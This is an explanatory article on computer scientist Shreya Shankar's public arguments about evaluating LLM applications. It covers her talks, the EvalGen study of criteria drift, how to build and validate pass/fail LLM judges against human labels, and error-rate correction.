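# Shreya Shankar's public arguments about LLM evaluation

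## Who Shreya Shankar is and where she has spoken about evaluation

Shreya Shankar is a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who studies how people build software on top of large language models (LLMs) and how they find out whether it works. Many teams now use one LLM to grade the output of another, because nobody can read every answer a busy product gives. Much of what Shankar has published and said in public since 2024 bears on who should check the grader. She argues, roughly, that people have to do it, and that they can't do it by writing down all the rules beforehand.

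She uses the word "eval" broadly, for any systematic measurement of how well an AI application works. The public benchmarks that rank models are a different thing. Husain and Shankar (2026), in *Evals Skills for Coding Agents*, separate the two: a benchmark such as MMLU measures a model's general abilities, while a product eval measures whether one team's pipeline works on that team's task and data. (A pipeline is a sequence of processing steps, some of them LLM calls, that turns inputs into outputs. Hamel Husain is the engineer with whom Shankar teaches a course on evals.)

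In an example from the AI company Anthropic, a flight-booking agent ends a conversation by telling the customer that the flight is booked. A few lines of code can verify this by looking for the reservation in the database, which is a code check. If the customer also asked about refunds and the agent replied with three paragraphs of legal text, no database query could settle whether the reply was clear. A person could read it and mark it pass or fail, which is human grading. In *Product Evals in Three Simple Steps*, Eugene Yan suggests starting with just a spreadsheet that has a column for the label. Or the team could use an LLM judge, a second model that is given the conversation and asked whether a traveller would understand the refund rules, yes or no.

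The person and the judge both need the trace, the full log of the interaction, including the agent's tool calls (its searches and database queries). The last message alone would not show that a booking had failed halfway.

Code is cheap to run and gives the same verdict every time, but it only covers what someone can write as a rule. People can grade almost anything, but they are slow. An LLM judge is fast and can handle a vague question like clarity, but it can be wrong in the same ways as any other language model output. On the podcast *How to Master AI Evals*, Shankar described a demonstration from her course in which the teachers paste a trace into ChatGPT and ask whether the assistant was correct. ChatGPT approves the trace and misses the error. The demonstration doesn't measure how often judges fail, and the question it uses is very broad. In an August 2026 remark reproduced in the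 compilation *Lessons from Shreya Shankar*, she defined a judge much more narrowly, as an LLM that looks at a trace and rules on one very specific failure mode, meaning one named kind of error that recurs across traces.

### Career

Shankar earned bachelor's and master's degrees in computer science at Stanford, then worked on the security of machine-learning models at Google Brain, according to her AI Engineer conference biography, *Shreya Shankar*. She then became the first machine-learning engineer at Viaduct, where she built infrastructure for data from connected vehicles. She has also been a software engineer at Facebook, and her doctoral adviser at Berkeley was Aditya Parameswaran, according to her *About Me*. She completed the doctorate in 2026. She is now a visiting assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon and starts there as a tenure-track assistant professor in 2027, with a courtesy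 appointment in the university's Human-Computer Interaction Institute.

### Talks and interviews

Her public appearances on evaluation, with a few on the data work around it, run as follows.

- Early 2023: Latent Space's *Grounded Research*, episode 5 of a podcast for AI engineers, on machine learning in production. A host's joke about Microsoft and Google chatbots flirting with people gives the approximate date.
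- March 2023: the podcast Gradient Dissent, on how engineers run machine learning in practice.
- 2024: one talk at the AI Engineer conference.
- 25 September 2024: Paper Club's *Validating The LLM Validators with Shreya* (2024), a Latent Space reading group on EvalGen, her system for building LLM judges from a developer's own grades. A club member presented the paper and Shankar joined for questions.
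- 30 September 2024: TWIML AI's *AI Agents for Data Analysis with Shreya Shankar* (2024), episode 703, on DocETL, her open-source system for analysing documents with LLMs.
- Probably autumn 2024: a second Paper Club session, on DocETL, which survives in a machine-made summary at Summify.
- 2025: Shankar's *Lessons in Building an IDE for Data Processing Agents* (2025), a talk at the LangChain Interrupt conference on why people struggle to write LLM pipelines.
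- Probably summer 2025: Vanishing Gradients, episode 57, on error analysis, LLM judges and processing millions of documents cheaply.
- September 2025: Lenny's Podcast's *Why AI evals are the hottest new skill for product builders*, with Husain, an introduction to evals for product managers.
- 2025: *How to Master AI Evals*, also with Husain, a walk through the same steps on real data.
- November 2025: Shankar's *Building Effective AI-Powered Data Systems* (2025), a survey of her research.
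- May 2026: the Weaviate Podcast, episode 135, on data agents, which NeatGuyCoding (2026), in *Data Agents*, summarised.
- June and July 2026: two sessions in Husain's AI Product Engineering series, the subjects of Husain's *Automating Error Analysis* (2026) and Husain's *Evals for Data Agents* (2026).
- 23 August 2026: Behind the Craft, with Husain, an audit of the host's own evals, published as Yang's *How to Build Better AI Evals with Claude Code in 5 Steps* (2026).
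- 23 October 2026: the Analytics Engineering Podcast, listed in The Analytics Engineering Roundup, on whether data agents can do real analysis.

Some of these appearances also promote the course. She and Husain had trained over 2,000 people by September 2025, according to Lenny's Podcast, and more than 4,500 by the following August, according to Yang, who offered his readers a discount. Shankar and Husain are also writing a book on evals for O'Reilly. So Shankar has a commercial interest in teams taking evals seriously. That doesn't make her arguments wrong, but it is some reason to rely more on the studies than on the podcasts.

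By 2026 much of her speaking was about data agents, LLM systems that answer business questions by querying databases and running code. Her July session presented the Data Agent Benchmark. Each of its 54 questions requires data from at least two database systems, and the data has problems found in real company records, such as the same customer appearing under differently formatted identifiers. NeatGuyCoding reports that in the original paper the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, got about 38% right on a single try. When each question got 50 tries and one correct try was enough, the best score was about 69%. Later leaderboard entries passed 60%, but with five tries per question, so the scores are not directly comparable. Husain notes that agents failed mostly because of bad plans and faulty implementation, not because they chose the wrong data, and that they often kept to a plan after the data had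 contradicted it.

The benchmark mostly avoids unreliable grading because nearly every question has one accepted answer, which a program can compare with the agent's. This makes it less realistic, since real analysis often has several defensible answers. The gap between 38% and 69% means that a correct answer was often among the 50 tries. Outside a benchmark there is no answer key, so a person or program would still have to identify the correct one.

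### The Latent Space interview

In her 2023 Latent Space interview, Shankar talked mostly about ordinary predictive models. The hosts had noticed her through a viral Twitter thread of principles for machine learning in production, and she told them that her doctorate was in databases, not in AI or machine learning. Nobody suggested using one LLM to judge another, but several of her later ideas about evaluation already appear in the interview, applied to other material.

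Shankar began with an interview study of engineers who keep machine-learning models running, later published at the CSCW conference. Her team interviewed three or four people at a time, tagged passages in the transcripts, and revised the tags and questions before the next interviews. After three or four rounds they had spoken to 18 practitioners. The themes were velocity, validation and versioning. Velocity means trying many ideas quickly, and the engineers talked about it most when describing development work. Shankar had half expected this to fade as organisations matured, but engineers at large companies with models in production also "throw 100 darts at the wall for five of them to stick". Validation means checking data and models before trusting them. Versioning means keeping the code and data behind each experiment so that someone can return to it. Shankar was happy with a crude method,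 such as saving a copy of the training data on every run.

Eighteen interviews can show that a practice exists and why people follow it, but not how common it is. Shankar also said, unprompted, that several of her own published principles had been about versioning, and that this may have biased the study a little. That is a fair worry about any study in which the researchers invent the categories as they read, and equally about the method she now teaches for reading traces.

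Shankar's complaint about test scores comes closest to her later subject. Models usually do worse in production than in development, and engineers have come to expect a drop of around 10%. One cause is leakage, where information that the model will not have in real use gets into its training. For example, an engineer might summarise a whole dataset, design the model's inputs around that summary, and only then set aside part of the data for testing, after it has already shaped the model. Shankar once looked through her colleagues' code at a previous company and found some form of leakage everywhere. She blamed their tools, which did nothing to prevent it, rather than their ability as developers. Her standard for her own research was that the performance an engineer measures in development should hold after deployment. An LLM judge that disagrees with the people it stands in for would fail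 the same standard.

She also talked about checks that raise too many alarms. At her previous company hardly anyone had validated the data going into the models, and the engineers in her study often saw performance fall without knowing why. Automatic tests can look for problems in incoming data, such as missing values, columns that don't match the expected format, or a change in the most frequent value. But machine-learning models tolerate some corrupted data, so a check that fires at every irregularity will often fire when the predictions are fine, and people start to ignore it. She proposed looking at the occasions when performance had really dropped and tuning the checks to those. The paper had just been rejected, she said, and her team was resubmitting it. Her later work on LLM output measures the same kind of mistake with the false failure rate, the share of outputs that a person graded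 good but the automatic checks failed.

She said little about LLMs themselves, and most of it was observation. In 2023, teams that put LLMs into production were fixing many of their bugs with filters, such as "do not output anything like this" or "return the answer in this format." A typical system combined calls to a model, a service that fetched recent records for the prompt, and a growing number of filters that the team had added by hand. By April 2024, Shankar listed the automatic writing of assertions for such pipelines as one of her projects. An assertion is a check, written as code or as a judge prompt, that returns true or false for one requirement. Her system SPADE derives assertions from the history of a developer's prompt edits, on the reasoning that someone who keeps adding instructions against the same mistake has revealed a requirement worth enforcing. AI Engineer reports that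 SPADE ran on more than 2,000 pipelines through LangSmith, a commercial tool for LLM developers.

Shankar thought shadow testing, an older method, was less useful for interactive LLM products. In shadow testing, a team runs a candidate model alongside the live one on the same inputs and compares the results without showing users the candidate's output. This worked well in predictive maintenance, where she had worked before and where users don't react to a prediction immediately. In an interactive product, the next input depends on the last output, so the test can't show how users would have responded to the candidate. She thought an adapted version might exist but did not offer one.

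When a host asked about her research method, she named grounded theory, which she credited to researchers in human-computer interaction. A researcher using it observes a little, updates her assumptions, observes again, and stops when the assumptions no longer change. Of the ideas in the interview, this one has lasted longest in her work. The error analysis that she and Husain teach applies the same procedure to traces instead of interview transcripts. The analyst reads the traces, writes free notes on what went wrong, groups the notes into failure modes, and counts them. The Lenny's Podcast episode also uses the method's vocabulary, with segments on "axial codes", the qualitative researcher's term for the groups, and "theoretical saturation", the point at which new material stops changing the findings. As Husain describes it, their 2026 software for the task also goes back over earlier traces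 whenever the analyst notes a new pattern. Her team had revised its tags between rounds of interviews in much the same way.

The stopping rule is weaker for traces than for interviews, however. According to Vanishing Gradients, Shankar advises having people review the first 50 to 100 traces. A fault that affects one trace in 200 has about a 60% chance of not appearing in a random hundred, so a reader could reach saturation without seeing it. Shankar knows such faults are common. She said in her 2025 conference talk that failures hide in a long tail, and that people often flag hundreds of issues in a collection of a thousand documents. The 2026 software chooses which traces to show next instead of drawing them at random, which should turn up rare faults sooner if they look unusual in a way it can detect.

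## Why she says grading standards cannot be fixed in advance

Shankar argues that people can't say what a good output looks like before they have read some, so in error analysis the analyst reads traces first and names the failure modes afterwards. Her case rests mainly on one study, *Who Validates the Validators?*, in which Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched developers build automatic checks for an LLM's output. The developers needed criteria, meaning stated requirements such as "contains no personal information", before they could grade an output, but they worked out many of their criteria by grading.

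Shankar and her coauthors called this criteria drift, meaning a change in people's grading standards that comes from grading outputs. They concluded that it is "impossible" to determine the criteria completely before people have judged some outputs. If so, a team that writes a rubric and gives it to an LLM judge before grading any outputs may be measuring its product against a standard the team would reject after reading some. The evidence is fairly good that people often revise their criteria once they start grading, but much weaker that determining them completely in advance is impossible.

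### How EvalGen works

The developers in the study used EvalGen, which Shankar and her coauthors had built into ChainForge, an open-source program for testing prompts. GPT-4 reads the developer's prompt and suggests criteria in plain language. The developer edits, deletes, and adds criteria, then chooses whether code or an LLM judge should check each one. GPT-4 writes several candidate assertions for every criterion, since any one may crash or check the wrong thing, and EvalGen runs them on all the outputs.

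Meanwhile, instead of just waiting, the developer grades outputs with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Verifying a judge completely would require a person to grade every output, which would make the judge unnecessary, so EvalGen works from a sample. It estimates which outputs are likely to be bad and alternates between likely bad and likely good ones. In the April 2024 preprint, Shankar and colleagues compared this method with random sampling over ten trials of 16 grades each. Assertion sets from random samples varied widely in quality, and the alternating method did better.

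When the developer stops grading, EvalGen keeps one candidate assertion for each criterion, choosing the one that agrees best with the grades without exceeding a limit on false alarms. A report card shows how well the chosen assertions match the grades.

EvalGen's use of a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down for each output is a compromise. It treats a thumbs-up as passing every criterion, but a thumbs-down does not show which criterion failed, although the developer can add a note. Three participants in the study found it hard to keep all their criteria in mind at once and wanted to grade each one separately.

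### The alignment score

EvalGen measures agreement with two numbers. Coverage is the share of outputs a person graded bad that the assertions also fail. The other number is the false failure rate, the share of good outputs that they wrongly fail. An output fails if any one assertion fails it. The alignment score is the harmonic mean of coverage and one minus the false failure rate:

alignment = 2 × coverage × (1 − false failure rate) ÷ (coverage + 1 − false failure rate)

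With coverage of 0.73 and a false failure rate of 0.39, the score is 2 × 0.73 × 0.61 ÷ 1.34, or 66.46%, where 0.61 is 1 − 0.39. A set of assertions scores zero if it passes everything or if it fails everything, even though failing everything gives perfect coverage.

Both versions of the paper describe the score a little loosely. The preprint's main text calls it "the harmonic mean of coverage and false failure rate", which would mean that false alarms raise the score. The correct formula is in Appendix A.3. The published version moves that formula into the main text but equates the score with F1, a standard measure in machine learning. F1 combines coverage with precision, the share of failed outputs that really are bad, so it usually gives a somewhat different number (about 69% in this example).

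### The comparison with SPADE

Before the user study, Shankar and her coauthors compared EvalGen with SPADE, her earlier system, which chooses both the criteria and the assertions without human input. For a medical task, GPT-3.5-Turbo extracted symptoms, medications and similar details from 84 transcripts of doctor-patient conversations, leaving out anything that identified the patient. For a product task, it wrote sales descriptions of 100 Amazon products from their details and customer reviews. Two of the authors graded every output and found 27 bad ones in the medical set and 49 in the product set.

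| Task and system | Assertions | Coverage | False failure rate | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, EvalGen | 3 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 48.29% |
| Medical, SPADE | 5 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 48.29% |
| Product, EvalGen | 4 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 66.46% |
| Product, SPADE | 9 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 54.35% |

On the product task, EvalGen caught about 36 of the 49 bad descriptions and SPADE about 24, with the same rate of false alarms. One reason may be the assertions they used to keep criticism out of the descriptions. SPADE produced a Python function that searched for phrases such as "never order" and "disappointed", while EvalGen used an LLM judge that checked whether the whole description was positive.

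Both systems did poorly on the medical task, missing two thirds of the bad outputs, although leaked personal information was a common fault there. Failing outputs by coin toss would score about 50%, slightly more than either system, but it would also fail half the good outputs, and the cap on false failures was 10%. On the product task, SPADE could not find any acceptable set until the cap was raised to 40%.

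SPADE had the advantage of using all the grades, while EvalGen used only 16 per task. But the authors wrote EvalGen's criteria themselves, apparently after two of them had graded everything, so the criteria reflected the standards of the people who had assigned the grades. In the published version they call the exercise a "sanity check", which seems right. It suggests that a person who already knows what she wants can choose better criteria than an automatic system, but it has no bearing on whether people discover what they want by grading.

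### What happened when nine people graded

The evidence for this claim comes from nine practitioners. Shankar and her co-authors recruited them through a Twitter post inviting people interested in "who validates the validators", and took the first nine who had built LLM pipelines for a company or product. People who answer such a post probably already have doubts about automatic grading.

Each participant used EvalGen over Zoom for up to 40 minutes while thinking aloud. In the task provided, GPT-3.5-Turbo was asked to pick out up to three well-known entities from each of 100 tweets and describe each entity in a sentence, without treating hashtags as entities. Seven participants began with criteria, usually the ones GPT-4 suggested, and two graded some outputs first. Both who graded first were glad they had, and one reported finding rules that were not in the prompt. One participant who began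 with criteria said afterwards that EvalGen should make everyone look at 20 examples before anything else.

Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a kind of bad output they had not thought of, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them, for example, required the extracted entities to be proper nouns and at first failed any output with an exception. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. Another participant noticed that some outputs had "#Nike" and others had "Nike", and began to wonder whether an entity from a hashtag was acceptable without the symbol. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," this participant said.

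Two other participants read the hashtag rule differently. One wanted no mention of Nike if it came from a hashtag, and the other wanted "Nike" without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same code, which looked for the "#" character and so suited only the second. More grading would not have helped the first, because none of the candidate checks matched that person's reading of the rule.

Adding a criterion after meeting an unexpected fault is ordinary learning and seems unavoidable. The proper-noun case is more ambiguous. The two participants may have always wanted "most" and worded it badly. Or they may have relaxed the criterion during grading because the model kept failing it, in which case the original criterion was better. The study can't distinguish these possibilities because it recorded only what the participants said and did during the session. A team that worries about the second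 possibility has a reason to write some criteria down first and justify every later change.

One participant twice gave a bad grade to an acceptable output to stay consistent with earlier grades. The Paper Club notes attribute this to anchoring bias. Annotators usually try to be consistent, with good reason, but these grades reflected a standard the participant no longer held, and EvalGen would have chosen assertions to match that standard.

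At the end, participants rated how well the assertions matched their grades, on a scale from 1 to 7. The ratings ran from 1 to 6 and averaged 3.8. In the preprint, Shankar and colleagues attribute the low ratings mainly to participants' uncertainty about their own criteria. But the five participants they identify as sounding unsure averaged 3.6 and the other four averaged 4.0, a negligible difference in a group this small. Bad candidate assertions, like the one for hashtags, could explain the low ratings just as well.

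### Would the criteria settle with more time?

Shankar and colleagues raise the possibility that the participants would have settled on their criteria after an hour or two of grading. They doubt it, because the participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs they saw, and new outputs keep arriving. They compare this to a court of law, where new cases keep testing what a standard means.

This argument is untested, because nobody in the study graded for long enough. It also proves less than it seems to, because criteria that depend on the outputs can still settle if the outputs stay much the same. After grading a few hundred outputs from one model and one prompt, a person may have seen most of what the pipeline does and have little left to revise until the team changes the model. Shankar and her coauthors come close to this view when they warn that users may have to regrade whenever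 the outputs change.

Later studies give some support to both sides. In *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), Chopra, Shankar and colleagues had 12 practitioners refine the scores that an LLM gave to essays, résumés and other records. Most discovered their criteria bit by bit as they worked, and one asked, "are these criteria ever going to be exhaustive?" The 2024 study had the same finding on different tasks, though Shankar is an author of both papers.

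The same team then built Attune, a system in which an LLM compares pairs of records, gives reasons for preferring one, and merges the reasons into a list of criteria. Eight people with expertise in healthcare, law, education or AI evaluation tried it for 35 to 40 minutes each. They checked the list near the start, added one or two criteria or deleted up to three, and rarely returned to it. Their criteria seem to have settled quickly, but they went on correcting scores and changing the scoring rules for the rest of the session, so some of the revision may have shifted to those. People may also accept a plausible list because it is already there.

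An independent team saw even less change. For *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues spent 12 weeks with a university group building a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. Teaching experts reviewed draft criteria, then saw chatbot answers next to an LLM judge's ratings. Where they disagreed with the judge, they clarified the wording, adjusted the scales and added context, but did not restructure the criteria, even after talking to the chatbot themselves. The researchers attribute this partly to the set-up, which did not let the experts immediately see how changing a criterion affected the judge's scores.

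None of these teams ran the most direct test, which would have one group write criteria before seeing any output and another write them after grading. People who wrote neither set would then decide which set better separated good outputs from bad in a fresh sample.

### Would a better model remove the problem?

EvalGen used GPT-4 to evaluate outputs from GPT-3.5-Turbo. Both models are now very old, and a current model would surely write fewer broken assertions. Shankar and colleagues argue that a better model would not be enough, because some of the misalignment came from preferences that participants had never put into words. One participant wanted the model to extract "Nike", while another accepted "Nike Shoes". The prompt doesn't specify which is right, so a more capable judge would still have to guess unless the user specified a preference.

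Their argument holds for preferences that differ from person to person, but it is weaker for the other part of criteria drift, the discovery of unexpected faults. A model can read all the outputs before anyone grades them and list many of those faults, which is roughly what Attune does. Even in 2024, eight of the nine participants were pleasantly surprised by GPT-4's suggestions. Better models should therefore shorten the search for criteria. Someone still has to decide which of the listed faults matter, and Attune's designers warn that its list may be incomplete.

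### Standards that move over weeks and months

Some of what looks like criteria drift may be inconsistent rating. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart, and included the same human-written idea in both. Each person's two ratings of that idea agreed only moderately (an intraclass correlation of 0.59, where 1 is perfect). Zhang and colleagues estimate that one person's rating would have to move by more than 4.4 points on a ten-point scale to be confident that the person's opinion had changed. But neither the average rating nor the weight the researchers gave to originality, clarity and the other criteria changed significantly, so they seem to have kept their criteria and applied them unevenly.

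Written criteria do not prevent this unevenness. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who graded chatbot answers over several rounds merged separate criteria into a few overall impressions, and sometimes gave the same score for different reasons.

The largest study, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), finds a different kind of shift. It analysed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models, and kept only pairs of models that had not changed between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1%. The share also rose among returning voters, although the site identifies voters by network address, which can confuse one person with another. When voters did pick a winner, the stronger model's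 win rate showed no trend in 2024.

Grading itself does not seem to have caused the harsher votes. People who joined later were harsher from their first recorded vote, and meeting a strong model in one comparison did not make a voter harsher in the next. Chen and colleagues think people's expectations rose as AI in general improved. The change was also in the opposite direction from the proper-noun case, where the graders became more lenient. So the study does not confirm criteria drift in Shankar's sense, but it gives a separate reason not to treat old grades as permanent.

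Changing standards also make it harder to tell why scores fell. The experiments in *Who Drifted* (2026) simulate a change in the LLM judge, for example by giving the same model a stricter scoring prompt, but the people who supply the reference grades can become stricter too. Zhang and colleagues recommend repeating some unchanged items in every round of grading. A product team could keep a few dozen old outputs and regrade them alongside the new ones, without looking at the earlier grades. If the old outputs now fail more often, at least part of the change comes from the graders.

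## When she says an LLM judge can be trusted

Shankar trusts an LLM judge when it checks for one kind of failure, answers only pass or fail, and agrees well enough with a person's labels on the same traces. Most of the work comes before building the judge, when the team has to find out which failures its system has. She and Husain went through the procedure on Lenny's Podcast with logs from Nurture Boss, whose AI assistant deals with tenants and apartment hunters for property managers.

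### Reading traces before writing tests

In one trace Husain demonstrated, a customer asked for a one-bedroom apartment with a study. The assistant searched the listings, found none, and politely ended the conversation. Nothing it said was false, but a leasing business doesn't want to lose a customer, so Husain noted that the assistant should have handed the conversation to a human. In another trace, the assistant offered a virtual tour, which the property didn't have. In a third, the customer's text messages arrived in fragments and the assistant couldn't follow them.

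Husain's rule is to write down the first error in a trace and move on to the next trace. This is fast, and later errors often follow from the first, though it will undercount errors that tend to come late in a conversation. He wants one person with domain expertise to do the reading, since committees make it slow and expensive. He recommends reading at least 100 traces, but he admitted that the number is mostly meant to make the job less intimidating. The reader should stop at saturation, which Shankar said some people reach after 40 or 60 traces and some after 15.

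An LLM then helps to group the notes. Claude's first attempt included "capability limitations", which Husain found too broad to act on, so he replaced the categories with more specific ones, such as problems with rescheduling a tour. A second model sorted each note into a category. Shankar likes to give that model a "none of the above" option so that she can see from those notes which categories are missing. Finally, Husain counted the notes in each category. Conversation flow had 17, but he warned against setting priorities by count alone, since a rarer failure may do more damage.

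Many of these failures don't need a judge. If the prompt didn't say how to format the answer, the team can add that instruction and check the format with a few lines of code. Shankar builds judges only for the "pesky" failures that continue after the prompt has described the right behaviour. In her experience, there are between four and seven of these.

Someone who knows the field may need even fewer LLM judges. *Eval Theatre* (Steve, 2026), a blog post on product management, describes an AI coach that Teresa Torres built to help people practise customer interviews. The coach kept suggesting questions that were too general. Torres knew that such questions nearly always contain words like "usually" or "typically", so a short code check for those words could be used instead of an LLM judge. It caught almost everything a human reviewer did.

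Shankar said on the podcast that she spends three or four days on the first round, including work on a few judges, and then perhaps 30 minutes a week. But Husain wrote in the FAQ for their course that error analysis and evaluation had taken 60–80% of development time on their projects (Willison 2025, *Frequently Asked Questions (And Answers) About AI Evals*). The larger figure probably includes a lot of ordinary debugging, but a team should still plan for more time than Shankar's estimate.

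### One failure, pass or fail

For the handoff problem, Husain showed a judge prompt that lists the situations in which the assistant should bring in a person, such as a request for a human, a sensitive complaint, or a same-day tour. The judge takes a trace as input and outputs whether a handoff error occurred.

Shankar argues that judging can be easier than the original task, though people often assume otherwise. The judge looks for one failure and has only two possible answers. The leasing assistant has to interpret a message, query a database, choose an action and write a reply, while the judge only has to decide whether a handoff was due. She said that LLM judges can do such narrow work "very reliably", but gave no figures.

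Her argument is convincing for handoffs, where the prompt can list the cases. It is less convincing when answering the single question takes as much knowledge as the original task. A judge checking only whether a diagnosis is correct still needs medical knowledge, and a judge can't detect the imaginary virtual tour without a list of the tours that exist.

Husain and Shankar both reject rating scales. Husain said that a one-to-five score lets people avoid deciding whether an output is good enough, and that nobody knows what the difference between 3.2 and 3.7 means. This part of the method was his before the course began: *Creating a LLM-as-a-Judge that drives business results* (Willison, 2024) describes an earlier guide in which he had one expert give a yes or no with a written critique. *Building eval systems that improve your AI product* (Husain and Shankar, 2025) argues that the critique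 keeps the nuance that the label loses, and it includes some critiques in the judge's prompt as examples. Pass-or-fail labels do hide some progress, since an output that improves from terrible to nearly acceptable fails both times.

### Checking the judge against a person

The expert's labels are the standard for the judge, even though the expert's criteria may drift during the work. Husain and Shankar divide the labelled traces into three sets. The team takes examples for the judge's prompt from 10–20% of the traces, revises the prompt against another 40–45%, and sets aside the rest for a final test. Without that last set, the team could keep adjusting the prompt until it suited the traces they had already seen.

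The obvious way to score the judge is the percentage of traces on which it agrees with the expert. Husain called this a dangerous metric, because most traces are usually fine. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose an expert reads 100 traces and finds a handoff error in 10. A judge that passes everything agrees with the expert 90% of the time and catches nothing. A second judge gives these results:

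| | Expert found an error | Expert found no error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags the trace | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| Judge passes the trace | 2 | 81 | 83 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The second judge agrees with the expert on 8 + 81 = 89 traces, one fewer than a judge that flags nothing. But someone who reads only the 17 traces it flags will find 8 of the 10 errors. Shankar advises looking at the two kinds of disagreement separately, here the 2 missed errors and the 9 false alarms, and revising the prompt until both are small. If a colleague reported only that a judge agrees 75% of the time, she would send them back to do this.

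Husain and Shankar use two rates to measure a judge. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of good outputs that the judge passes, here 81 of 90, or 90%. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of bad outputs that it fails, here 8 of 10, or 80%. TNR is the same as coverage in EvalGen, and TPR is one minus EvalGen's false failure rate. The names are easy to mix up because "positive" here means a pass. Later in the article, Husain and Shankar call a missed harmful suggestion a false negative, but by their own definitions it is a false positive.

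In his later checklist for coding agents, skills.sh's *Validate Evaluator* (2026), Husain sets a target of more than 90% for both rates while the team is revising the prompt. He recommends about 50 passing and 50 failing traces for each failure mode, which would leave only about 20 of each for the final test after the split. A judge that catches 18 of 20 bad traces scores 90%, but its real rate could plausibly be between about 70% and 97%. A sample of 20 is therefore too small to distinguish a good judge from a mediocre one, though it is enough to reject a bad one.

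### Correcting the count

In the example the judge flags 17% of traces when only 10% contain the error. Shankar said on the podcast that the course also teaches how to correct for such mistakes. The course's software package, PyPI's *judgy*, uses the Rogan–Gladen correction, which comes from medical testing:

true pass rate = (observed pass rate + TNR − 1) ÷ (TPR + TNR − 1)

The judge passed 83% of the traces, so the corrected pass rate is (0.83 + 0.80 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.63 ÷ 0.70 = 0.90, and the corrected error rate is 10%.

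The formula has to give the right answer on these 100 traces, because the two rates came from them. It becomes useful on new, unlabelled traces. If the judge flags 24% of next month's traces, the corrected error rate is 20%, which is double the earlier rate, although the raw flag rate has risen by less than half.

The package requires TPR and TNR to add up to more than 1, since otherwise the judge does no better than chance. Even then, the corrected error rate can be very uncertain. If a judge raises nine false alarms on 90 good traces, its actual false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 18%. A large new batch with 17% of traces flagged would contain about 16% errors if that rate were 5%, but about 3% if it were 15%. So a team should report a range with the corrected figure. *judgy* produces one by resampling the data, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*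 (2025) derives one from a similar correction.

The correction also depends on the judge making mistakes at the same rate on new traces as on the labelled ones. In *Discord Channel Fetcher with Thread Support*, an archive of the course's chat, a student quotes the course text's warning that many teams never recheck a judge after aligning it, even though production data can drift and model updates can change behaviour.

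### Separate components and live traffic

Judging only the final answer doesn't show a team which part of the system to repair. At the 2024 Paper Club session, Shankar advised evaluating each component separately and looking for the bottleneck. The 2025 article by Husain and Shankar applies this to systems that look up documents before answering. The team first measures what share of the relevant documents the search step finds, because a model can't answer from a document it never received. The team waits until the search works well before concentrating on whether the answers stick to the documents and address the question. For agents, Husain and Shankar recommend a table of failures, with rows for the last step that succeeded and columns for the step that failed. It might show that most failures happen when the agent runs a database query it has just written. They still check first whether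 the whole session achieved the user's goal, because a session can fail even when every component passes its own check.

Shankar also wants judges to run on production traces. A team could sample 1,000 a day, she said, and track the failure rate of its actual product. This is a good answer to the worry that test cases are cleaner than real requests. But a handoff judge only checks for handoff errors, so someone still has to read fresh traces to find new kinds of failure.

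### How well judges agree with people

Recent measurements support her insistence on checking judges more than her confidence in them. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from AICET at the National University of Singapore, reports a test in which 14 LLMs judged feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. The judges recognised more than 96% of the correct feedback but caught less than 25% of the incorrect feedback. At these rates, the Rogan–Gladen formula divides by only about 0.21, so an error of one percentage point in the observed pass rate becomes an error of nearly five points in the corrected one. AICET's companion page, *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, reports that calibrating against a small amount of human data reduced the error more than the best combination of all 14 models. A team with such a judge would therefore do better to label some traces than to add more judges.

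Published evaluations often have the same problem with raw agreement. *Reliability without Validity* audited 21 judges over roughly 541,000 judgments and compared raw agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 33 to 41 percentage points lower. In the leasing illustration, the judge that passes everything has a kappa of 0, and the useful one has about 0.53. Some judges in the audit gave the same verdicts when asked again but were strongly influenced by the order of the answers, so repeating a judge's run is no substitute for comparing its verdicts with a person's.

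*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) reports the lowest figure. On a benchmark in which the worse of two answers is designed to look better, 50 open-weight judges agreed with the human labels only 45.6% of the time, which is below chance. Across eight benchmarks, the average was 62.5%. Some of that disagreement comes from the labels. On one of the eight, people agreed with each other only 64.6% of the time, while the judges agreed with the labels 69.7% of the time.

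These judges chose between two answers, and the labels came from annotators rather than a product's own expert. Shankar's kind of judge has an easier task, and its makers have tuned it on their own examples, so it may well do much better, but none of these studies tested one. The Singapore judges did assess one piece of feedback at a time, and their results show that a judge can approve nearly all good output and still miss most bad output.

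### The 2025 dispute over whether teams need evals

In 2025 some engineers argued that teams could do without evals. *AI PM's Guide to LLM Judges* (Gupta, Husain and Shankar, 2025) summarises a tweet claiming that successful products don't strictly need evals, and that evals may even be correlated with failure. The main example was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whose makers supposedly ran none. Podcast host Lenny Rachitsky recalled one of its lead engineers saying that the team went by "vibes", meaning they used the product and noticed whether it felt right.

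There is a good argument behind this. People who build a coding agent use it all day and can recognise bad code. They can also watch what other users do. Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, reports that the team gives new features to Anthropic's employees first and releases only those that enough employees keep using. Continued use is closer to what the company wants to know than a judge's score is. Labelling traces also takes days that the team could spend on the product. And a badly aligned judge can be worse than no judge, because people act on its scores. Shankar agreed that some teams had built judges, later discovered that the verdicts didn't match their own expectations, and turned against evals altogether.

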